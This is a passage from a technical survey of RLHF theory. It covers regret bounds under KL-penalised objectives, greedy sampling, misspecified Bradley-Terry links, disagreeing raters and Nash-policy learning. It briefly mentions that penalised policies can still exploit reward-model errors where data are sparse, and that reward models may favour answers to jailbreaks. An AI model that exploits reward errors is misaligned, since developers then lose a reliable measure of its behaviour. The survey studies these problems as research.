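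Comparing two of these arms cancels their shared contribution. Each weight in this example has size 0.0075, and a million well-chosen comparisons would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.002, which is accurate enough to get nearly every sign right. The lower bound for comparisons on the hypercube is only 0.0015. The factor √κ* would therefore affect a developer whose raters approve or reject single answers and approve nearly all of them, but not one whose raters choose the better of two good answers.

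Even with single arms, the number of rounds needed depends on which arms are available. *Learning What to Recommend* tests this with 128 saturated arms in eight dimensions, a finite version of its hard problem. Its main algorithm, MULog, multiplies the uncertainty about an arm's log-odds by the square root of the sigmoid's slope at that arm, so it avoids arms whose labels are nearly certain. With only the saturated arms, MULog needed several thousand rounds to bring the gap in probability below 0.01.

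The experiment then added 14 probe arms with log-odds near zero. Their rewards are much lower, so no good policy would recommend them, but their labels contain far more information about the unknown signs. MULog played them often and reached the same gap within a few hundred rounds in most runs. Uniform exploration and a Thompson sampling method designed for low cumulative regret improved less, because neither favors the probe arms. If APO weighted its uncertainties by slope, as MULog does, it would compare near-ties more often.

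## Policies kept close to a reference model

The gaps in the previous sections are differences in reward alone between a policy and one that always gives the best response. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference policy, and the best policy under this objective still gives weaker responses some of the time. Small errors in the estimated reward then do much less harm, and regret can grow like log T, whereas the lower bounds on duel regret grow like √T.

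### The penalised objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref),

where the response a comes from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the relative entropy of the earlier proofs:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference rarely gives. A small η means a strong penalty. With many prompts, the value is J averaged over them.

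As in Li and Yan's setting, where β was 1/η, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential weight,

π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(ηr(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(a) = (1/η) log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + (1/η) log Z. When we put this into J, the reference policy cancels:

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π, π*).

The divergence is never negative, so no policy beats π*, and the loss of any other policy is

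J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) KL(π, π*).

### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and η = 1. The optimal policy does the same. A learner that estimates one response to be better by 0.1 gives it with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%, and its loss is about 0.00125. If the error were 0.01, the loss would be about 0.0000125, a hundred times smaller.

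A policy that always gives the response with the highest estimate loses nothing here, because the responses are equally good. But if the first response is better by 0.09 and the learner, again with an error of 0.1, estimates that the second is better by 0.01, that policy loses 0.09, while the penalised policy still loses about 0.00125. The table repeats this calculation for weaker penalties, and for a version with all gaps ten times smaller.

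| η | Loss with an error of 0.1 | Loss with an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.000125 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.0060 |
| No penalty | 0.090 | 0.0090 |

The same pattern holds for any number of responses. Let e(a) be the error in the estimated reward of a, and let π_s be the optimal policy for the reward r + s·e, which moves from the true reward at s = 0 to the estimate at s = 1. The loss of the learner's policy π₁ is then

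η ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(e) ds,

where Var_s is the variance under π_s. If D is the largest error in any reward gap, this variance is at most D²/4, so the loss is at most ηD²/8. It is also never more than D. An equal error in all the rewards has no variance, so the constant that comparisons cannot identify does no harm.

In the sphere example from the discussion of policy quality, the loss was quadratic because the best response changed gradually with the weights. With a penalty, the response probabilities change gradually whatever the shape of the response set.

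### From squared errors to log T

The √T lower bounds for duel regret rely on near-ties. When one response is better by only about √(d/T), a learner cannot tell which one it is, so it loses about that much in a constant fraction of the rounds. Under the penalised objective, an error of this size loses at most about ηd/T per round, or about ηd over T rounds. Near-ties therefore no longer force regret of order √T, even though the learner still cannot identify the better response.

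The logarithm comes from adding up losses that shrink as 1/t. If a learner compares the same two nearly tied responses in every round, the squared error of its estimated gap after t labels is about 4/t, so its expected loss is about η/(2t). Over T rounds, these losses add up to about (η/2) log T, which is about 7 for η = 1 and T = 1 million. Without the penalty, the previous section's calculation for two good responses implies a regret of at least 130 on some near-tie.

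In this two-response example, a wide gap need not raise the loss either. At a true gap u, the squared error after t labels is about 1/(tσ̇(u)), and the variance under the optimal policy contributes a factor σ̇(ηu). The loss is therefore about

ησ̇(ηu) / (2tσ̇(u)).

For η = 1, the two slopes cancel and the loss is 1/(2t) at any gap. For η above 1, saturation reduces the loss, since the optimal policy almost always gives the better response and depends little on the exact gap. For η below 1, where the penalty is stronger, saturation increases the loss. At η = 0.5, the loss is about 37/t when u = 10, compared with 0.25/t at a near-tie.

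### Learning with an exploration bonus

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic regret bound for a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. They explain that earlier analyses discarded the penalty terms and summed the errors instead of their squares, which gave regret bounds of order √T.

In their setting, each prompt comes from a fixed distribution, and the learner draws one response from its policy and sees its reward plus noise. The learner has N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and one of them is the true one. It fits a reward to its data, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and uses the exponential-weights policy for the sum. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is of order

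η · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is a form of the eluder dimension.

The bonus also solves a problem in the proof. The integral above measures errors under policies between the optimum and the learner's own, but the learner only has data from policies it has used. Zhao and colleagues show that if the bonus makes the estimate too high for every response, the relevant squared error is largest under the learner's current policy, which is the policy it samples from.

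They study noisy rewards and state that the results extend readily to preferences. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, work out this extension for the Bradley-Terry model, comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Their regret is also logarithmic for a family of penalties that includes KL.

### Greedy sampling and the exponential in η

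Calculating a bonus for a large model takes a lot of compute. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) omits it. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference policy, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and adopts the exponential-weights policy for the fitted reward. The method is "greedy" only in that it uses the estimated reward without a bonus, and it still chooses responses at random.

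This works because the penalty makes the policy explore. With rewards between 0 and 1, every exponential-weights policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference does. No response that the reference gives can disappear. The regret bound in their main theorem is of order

e^η · d · log(NT/δ).

That theorem covers a general preference model, which does not require latent rewards, and a similar logarithmic bound holds under Bradley-Terry.

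The exponential arises when the proof uses data from one policy to bound errors under another. The probabilities that two exponential-weights policies give a response can differ by a factor of up to e^(2η), so the squared error under one policy can be up to e^(2η) times larger than under the other. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, traced the dependence on η through the proofs of Wu and Yang's team and found a factor of ηe^(2η) for Bradley-Terry and ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) for general preferences.

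Wang and colleagues also remove the eluder dimension, using the following argument.

1. Standard statistical theory limits the sum of the squared errors under all past policies to order log(NT/δ).
2. Every past policy covers the current one up to the factor e^(2η). The current squared error is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average past one, or of order e^(2η) log(NT/δ)/t.
3. Multiplying by η and summing 1/t over the rounds gives a regret of order ηe^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

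The eluder dimension is unnecessary here because every past policy gave positive probability to any action the current policy might take. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the N candidates and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With rewards in this range, κ is at most about 5, so the factor e^(2η) does not come from saturated comparisons. For rewards with range R, the exponent would be 2ηR, and saturation would loosen the bound further.

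Wang and colleagues also analyse a learner with a bonus for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Its regret is of order min(ηd, √(dT)), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend exponentially on η. The table compares the two bounds for d = 1,000 and T = 1 million, omitting constants and factors that contain N.

| η | Greedy sampling, ηe^(2η) log T | With a bonus, min(ηd, √(dT)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
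| 3 | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10⁹⁰ | 32,000 |

Greedy sampling has the better guarantee only when η is below about 2. At η = 10, its bound is far above 1 million, the most that any of these policies could lose in total. InstructGPT's penalty, which is in the range that Li and Yan quote, corresponds to an η of about 50. If InstructGPT's rewards lay between 0 and 1, e^(2η) would be about 10⁴³.

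The exponential is therefore a property of the greedy guarantee, and some learners can avoid it. A simulation by Wang and colleagues agrees with the general pattern, though it is too small to test the exponential rate. It has three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and the learners observe rewards directly. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the method with a bonus at small and moderate η, but higher regret when η was large.

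The regret in the greedy theorems also counts only the loss of the learned policy's response. The opposing response comes from the reference policy in every round, so its expected loss never shrinks. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, a uniform reference and η = 1, the reference policy loses 0.12 under the penalised objective. If regret averaged the losses of both responses, as duel regret does, it would grow by at least 0.06 per round. Drawing the opposing response from the previous round's policy avoids this.

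### Lower bounds, and what happens as the penalty vanishes

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logarithm is necessary. For K unrelated responses with noisy rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that when η is at most √(T/K), every learner has regret of at least order ηK log(T/(η²K)) on some problem. The paper's algorithm, which adds a bonus, has regret of at most order ηK log²T.

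The usual hard problem, in which one response is slightly better than the rest, is too easy here because a strongly penalised policy with a uniform reference chooses that response with probability only about 1/K, so misjudging it adds little loss. Ji and colleagues therefore make half of the responses slightly better or worse than a baseline, so that the losses from many small mistakes add up. A difference of √(K/t) is hard to detect at round t but easy much later, so they draw the rewards from a continuous interval, which contains differences at every scale, and some remain hard to detect throughout learning. The loss at round t is then of order ηK/t, and the total over T rounds grows like log T.

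This bound also holds for comparisons, up to constants, because the Gumbel simulation from the discussion of duel regret shows that t duels contain no more information than 2t noisy rewards.

As the penalty weakens, the quadratic regime begins later. The typical error after t rounds is about √(K/t), and the bound ηD²/8 is smaller than D only once this error is below 8/η. If η exceeds about √(T/K), the errors hardly become that small within T rounds. Ji and colleagues prove that regret is then of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of η. In their simulation with four responses and a million rounds, this threshold is η = 500. Without a penalty, the worst-case regret grew like √t after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and it slowed more for smaller η.

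*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a similar limit on the number of samples needed for a final policy with a penalised loss of at most ε. When ε is small, this number is at least of order η log N/ε. With η = 1, it grows like 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. Without a penalty, it grows like 1/ε², which is 10,000 for the same ε.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* finds that the number of samples needed to learn from a fixed dataset with separate responses grows like η/ε as long as η is below about 1/ε. With a weaker penalty it grows like 1/ε², and the penalty's advantage disappears. Zhao, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Learning Offline f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, achieve the 1/ε rate under the KL penalty with data that cover only the optimal policy. Wu and Yang's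 team reach the same rate in ε with greedy sampling, without the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues needed. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, the greedy policy moved entirely onto responses that the data barely cover, which a penalised policy cannot do. If the data cover the optimal policy, they also cover every policy the learner could choose, up to a factor of e^(2η).

### The claim of bounded regret

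In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (April 2026), Kang claimed that the regret of greedy RLHF does not grow with T. This doesn't contradict the log T lower bound, because Kang measures a different loss. "Temperature-zero regret" is the reward the learner would lose by always giving the response with the highest fitted reward. It excludes both the penalty and the random responses that the learner shows to raters.

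The learner can identify the best response early. If one response leads by a clear margin, the probability of ranking another first falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities is finite. The penalised policy keeps improving for longer because its probabilities depend on the size of each gap as well as its sign. Kang proves that, with a fixed dataset collected from the reference policy, a constant multiple of log(1/ε) comparisons is enough for a temperature-zero loss of ε.

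The theorem's main conditions are that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, that the set is compact (roughly, a finite number of candidates can approximate all of it), and that under every candidate the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin m. The learner must also find the exact best fit to its data in every round.

The margin excludes the near-ties that produce the √T lower bounds. With two responses and a gap of m, a learner needs on the order of 1/m² comparisons to tell which is better, and each wrong choice before then loses m. The total loss is of order 1/m, which is bounded for a fixed m but grows to order √T if m can be as small as 1/√T. Kang obtains the constants from compactness without calculating them, so the theorem doesn't give the number of comparisons a particular problem needs. The margin is also a strong condition for a language model,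 which can write many answers that differ only in a word or two.

### Is the penalised optimum a good target?

A small penalised loss means that a policy is close to π*, but π* can be far from the best response. Ji and colleagues note that logarithmic penalised regret may not imply low ordinary regret. The table gives the latent reward that π* loses when one of two responses has a latent reward 1 higher than the other.

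| η | Reference gives the better response half the time | Reference gives it 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |

At η = 1, a learner that has found π* exactly still gives the worse response 27% of the time in the middle column and almost always in the right-hand column, and more data cannot change this.

Let p be the probability that the reference gives the best response. A policy that always gives this response pays a penalty of log(1/p)/η, and π* has at least as high a value. For every policy, therefore,

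ordinary gap ≤ penalised loss + log(1/p)/η.

A developer who wants an ordinary gap of ε must make both terms small. With only this bound, that requires η of order log(1/p)/ε. The number of samples, η log N/ε, then becomes log(1/p) log N/ε², the slow rate that the penalty seemed to avoid. For regret with K responses and a uniform reference, the same calculation balances ηK against T/η, up to logarithms. These are equal at η = √(T/K), where both are √(KT), so the fast rates do not get around the ordinary lower bounds. The greedy guarantee is even less useful here because the factor e^(2η) limits η to about (log T)/2.

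One argument for the penalty is that the learned reward may be wrong in ways that more comparisons do not correct. Suppose the reference policy gives some bad response once in a million times, and the fitted reward for that response is mistakenly 1 higher than for every other response. A policy that maximises the fitted reward would always give the bad response. With η = 5, the penalised policy would give it about once in 6,700 times. Zhao and colleagues add that training without a penalty can damage a model's existing abilities, such as solving mathematics problems. If the reference policy has such abilities and the reward doesn't measure them, staying close to the reference is part of what the developer wants.

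But the regret theorems do not account for this protection. They assume that the true reward is among the candidates, so the learner's errors vanish with enough informative data. They also do not establish how strong the penalty should be when the reward is wrong. In the example, the protection disappears at η = 20, where the policy gives the bad response 99.8% of the time. Wu, Shi and their co-authors also warn that a policy trained with a KL penalty can still exploit errors in the reward model where data are sparse.

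## When human answers do not follow the sigmoid

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that the sigmoid of a difference in one latent reward gives the probability of each human answer. If it doesn't, more comparisons make the learner more certain of its fitted reward without making that reward correct. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real win probabilities, as measured by relative entropy averaged over the pairs that raters compared.

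In one of their simulations, the answers did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, although the closest Bradley-Terry model was known. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was about as close to its target as it was when the answers followed the sigmoid. But its predicted win probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 with the sigmoid answers.

Because the average runs over the compared pairs, a learner that chooses its own comparisons affects which reward it converges to when the model is wrong, as well as how fast its estimate improves. When the model is right, the learner's choices affect only how fast the estimate improves.

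### A different link with the same order

Suppose a latent reward exists, but the win probability is an increasing function of the reward gap other than the sigmoid. The table shows the gap that a Bradley-Terry fit would estimate for a single pair after unlimited answers from each of three such raters. The probit rater follows Thurstone's normal distribution, and the last rater follows the sigmoid but guesses 10% of the time.

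| True gap | Twice as consistent, σ(2u) | Probit | Guesses 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 15.1 | 2.8 |

The sizes are wrong, but the better response always comes out ahead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why this order survives when one fit has to reconcile many pairs. Suppose that every response has its own free reward, and that both responses in each comparison come independently from the same pool. The fitted rewards r̂ then satisfy, for every response a,

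average over b of σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = average over b of P(a beats b).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of a, its chance of beating a random opponent. The left-hand side increases with r̂(a), so the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. With any increasing link, a response with a higher latent reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher Borda score.

A policy that always gives the best response needs only this ranking, so any increasing transformation of the reward would suffice, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. A penalised policy also needs the sizes of the reward gaps, because it weights each response by e^(ηr). With a true gap of 1, a uniform reference and η = 1, it should give the better of two responses 73% of the time. Raters who are twice as consistent would raise this to 88%, and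 halving η would bring it back to 73%. No single η can correct for raters who sometimes guess, because guessing shrinks an estimated gap of 5 by 44% but a gap of 1 by only 11%.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats the link as unknown and, instead of fixing η, limits the policy's divergence from the reference directly. The unit of reward then no longer matters, but the proportions between reward gaps still do. Varied comparisons can reveal these proportions because the gap between responses a and c is the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. A rescaling that kept the order of the gaps but changed their proportions would break this equality for some triple of responses.

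Kallus tested methods that estimate the link and the policy together. The simulated raters followed an equal mixture of two sigmoids, which Kallus moved further and further apart. When the two coincided, all methods did well. As they separated, reward fell for policies trained with DPO, which assumes the sigmoid, while a method that estimated the link by smoothing the labels had the highest reward throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model gave a similar but noisier pattern. Both experiments used artificial answers, so they measure the harm a wrong link can do, but not how far people's answers depart from the sigmoid.

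### Why a linear reward can misrank unseen pairs

The ranking can fail when responses share weights. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 more than an incorrect one, and each unit of politeness is worth 2. Raters who guess 10% of the time have compared pairs of responses that differ either only in correctness or only by one unit of politeness. From the table, the fitted weights are 2.8 for correctness and 1.7 for politeness, which rank both kinds of pair correctly.

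The policy then chooses between a correct response and an incorrect one that is two units more polite. The correct response is better by 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, but the fitted gap is 2.82 − 2 × 1.68 = −0.53, so the policy picks the incorrect one. More comparisons of the same two kinds would only shrink the confidence ellipsoid around the wrong weights.

A linear reward can misrank a pair even when all raters agree on it. Suppose length is the only feature, and three responses have 10, 100 and 110 words. All raters prefer the 100-word response to the 110-word one, and both to the 10-word one. Raters therefore prefer the longer response in the two pairs that differ by 90 and 100 words, and the shorter one only in the pair that differs by 10. The fit gives length a positive weight as a result, so it ranks the 110-word response above the 100-word one. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and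 colleagues that such failures exist for a broad family of loss functions, including the logistic loss, even when the data include every rater's preference on every pair. If each response had its own free reward, Bradley-Terry fitting would rank a unanimous pair correctly.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose that 70% of raters have a reward gap of +1 for response a over response b, and the other 30% have a gap of −4. Each rater follows the sigmoid exactly. Response a then wins

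0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 51.7%

of comparisons, and the fit reports a gap of +0.07 in its favour. The mean gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a policy that chooses a loses 0.5 in mean reward, however many comparisons it learned from.

Under the sigmoid, the win rate barely depends on how strongly the minority feels. If the minority's gap were −40 instead of −4, a would still win 51.2% of comparisons, although the mean gap would be −11.3. A population in which everyone has a gap of +0.07 would also produce the original 51.7%. Halpern and colleagues note that win rates can reliably identify the response with the higher mean reward only if the link is linear, as in the analysis of Doubler. With a linear link, the average win probability depends only on the average gap.

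*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms the low-income students who need them. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for information about the rater that is missing from the data, such as family income. The same problem arises when a developer combines comparisons made for different purposes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

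Scores would avoid this error, because least-squares regression on them converges to the mean reward, but different people's scores would have to be on the same scale.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues on how much mean reward can be lost by learning from comparisons. The bounds assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow σ(s(r − r')), so the reward range in the sigmoid's units is at most s. For large s, the best policy's mean reward can be about s times that of a policy that maximises the fitted reward, and this ratio is at most of order s². If each rater answers only once, no method can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. A wide reward range therefore does harm in this setting even with unlimited data.

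More answers from each rater would reveal the disagreement, although they would not by themselves determine the mean gap. In the 70/30 example, a would win both of two independent answers from the same rater 37% of the time, compared with 27% if all raters were alike. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per rater are enough under mild structural conditions, so the limit on pairwise choices depends on whether the learner knows which answers came from the same person.

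Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of possible scores for each response, which is wide where the data conflict. In their experiments, penalising wide distributions made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

### Preferences without a latent reward

Disagreement can also produce preferences that no reward explains. Suppose three raters rank three responses as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each rater is consistent, but a rater chosen at random prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 2/3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to show that averaging can break transitivity. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair. One person can also have cyclic preferences, for example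 by judging some pairs on accuracy and others on style.

Without a latent reward, the suboptimality gap has no meaning, so policy quality needs another definition. There are three common choices:

- The **Condorcet winner** beats every other response with probability above 1/2. It may not exist, as in the cycle above.
- The **Borda winner** has the highest Borda score. It always exists, possibly with ties, but depends on the pool of opponents.
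- The **Nash policy** chooses responses at random so that it wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. It always exists, and it is sometimes called a minimax policy because it maximises the worst-case win rate.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner, and the Nash policy always gives it. In general, the Condorcet and Borda winners can differ. For example, if a beats both b and c with probability 0.51, and b beats c with probability 0.99, then a is the Condorcet winner, but b is the Borda winner because its average probability of winning is 0.74, compared with 0.51 for a.

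| Response | Borda score against the other two | Fitted Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.51 | 0 |
| b | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| c | 0.25 | −0.78 |

Response a is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives it. Response b is the Borda winner and has the highest fitted reward. The fitted model predicts that b beats response a 67% of the time, but b wins only 49% of the time.

The Borda winner depends on c, a response no good policy would give. If c made up less than about 2% of the opponents, a would have the higher Borda score. If raters never compared b with c, the fit would also put a first. A language model can easily change these proportions by writing many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This requires choosing a measure of similarity between responses.

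Raters can exploit the same dependence by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% of raters who prefer a to b also voted for c against b, b's Borda score would fall to at most 0.49, and a would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of such incentives.

Even how developers process the labels can change which response ranks first. When a pair has repeated answers, some developers keep only the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many of these majority votes they win, so response a comes first with two wins.

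The best criterion depends on what the developer wants. The Borda winner suits a developer who wants a response that does well against a typical alternative, and it tends to be a compromise that few people strongly oppose. Mehta and colleagues (2023) use this criterion in their active method, which compares responses with random opponents. These comparisons may often be saturated, but their labels estimate the Borda score directly, even if preferences are cyclic. The Condorcet winner and the Nash policy suit a developer who wants a policy that no alternative beats on average.

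In the cyclic example, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Social choice theorists call such a distribution a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the idea to training language models. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries reach the best possible ratio of about s/2 for mean reward. Exact copies of a response do not affect a maximal lottery, but near copies can.

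### Learning a Nash policy from comparisons

To find a Nash policy, a learner can fit the win probabilities directly and then compute the policy from them. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use the model

P(a beats a') = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(a')),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the two responses then changes the sign of the argument, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. The linear Bradley-Terry model is a special case: adding a constant feature to every response allows Θ to produce θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(a'). But Θ can also describe cycles. If three responses have features at equally spaced points on a circle, Θ = [[0, 0.8], [−0.8, 0]] reproduces the cycle with probabilities of 2/3.

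Part of the reduction to logistic bandits still holds. The argument of the sigmoid is linear in the entries of Θ, so each comparison is still a logistic observation, and Lee and colleagues estimate Θ by maximum likelihood. The feature vector for each comparison now contains all products of one feature of a and one feature of a', instead of feature differences. With ten features, the learner has 45 unknowns instead of ten. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out the practical advantage that computation for models of this form grows only linearly with the number of responses.

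Without a penalty, the loss is 1/2 minus the policy's win rate against its strongest opponent, rather than a gap in latent reward. Always giving b in the earlier example has a loss of 0.01, because a beats it 51% of the time. In the 2/3 cycle, always giving any one response has a loss of 1/6. With a penalty, Lee and colleagues also subtract each policy's departure from the reference, as in the previous section, and show that the loss is at most of the order of the squared error in Θ. This again allows regret to grow like a power of log T.

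They analyse two algorithms. In greedy sampling, one player uses the Nash policy for the current estimate of Θ while the other explores, and the regret includes only the first player's loss. In explore-then-commit, both players explore for a fixed period and then use the estimated Nash policy. The table omits most logarithms and inverts the paper's κ to match the earlier sections.

| Algorithm | Regret with a penalty | Regret for any penalty strength, including none |
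|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | ηκd⁴(log T)²/C | d²√(κT/C) |
| Explore-then-commit | κ√(ηρT)/C² | (κ²ρT²/C⁴)^(1/3) |

Here Θ has rank at most 2ρ, and C measures how well exploration covers the least-covered directions in feature space. Unlike earlier greedy guarantees for general preferences, the greedy bound does not grow exponentially with η. Lee and colleagues assume that C is above zero to get this result. Under a KL penalty they can drop the assumption, but the bound then contains a factor of e^η again.

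The paper describes the explore-then-commit bounds as free of powers of d, treating C as roughly constant. But its features have length at most 1, so the average squared feature is at most 1/d in at least one direction, and C is therefore at most 1/d. This means the bound κ√(ηρT)/C² contains a factor of at least d². For greedy sampling with d = 10 and T = 1 million, the bound without a penalty exceeds 600,000 even when logarithmic factors are left out, while the first player can lose at most 500,000. These results tell us more about how regret grows over very long runs than about how many comparisons a developer needs.

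### How well the model fits people's choices

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, a must beat c 88% of the time. Testing this directly requires many answers on each of the three pairs, so a dataset with one answer per pair is not enough.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor test of whether answers follow the sigmoid. If every reward gap were 1, even a learner that knew the rewards exactly would predict only 73% of answers correctly. The accuracy of about 70% that Li and colleagues found therefore does not show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public preference datasets and reached accuracies between 74% and 82%, but another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures do not measure agreement with people.

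Individual cycles are also weak evidence against Bradley-Terry. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates describe language models rather than people, and they are compatible with Bradley-Terry, under which three equally good answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time by chance.

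One experiment suggests that people's answers depend on how a developer asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained some participants to judge stretches of behaviour by total reward and others by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Each criterion predicted the choices of people trained to use it notably better than those of a control group. The experiment tested which quantity people compare, but did not test whether their choice probabilities follow the sigmoid.

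The case for Bradley-Terry therefore rests more on its usefulness than on evidence that it fits human answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a useful approximation that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation to a complex process, with a simple loss as its main advantage, and notes that real labels also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and differences in values. The Borda result supports using the model when a developer only needs a broadly acceptable response from a well-sampled pool. It gives less support for using the model to estimate large gaps or to choose between responses unlike those that raters compared.

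Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the model holds exactly. If the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent, the latent reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. A developer can arrange this by drawing winners from a good generator and losers from a bad one, although the fitted reward then describes the two generators rather than anyone's judgment. Writing each winner by editing the loser breaks the independence, so the model may no longer fit.
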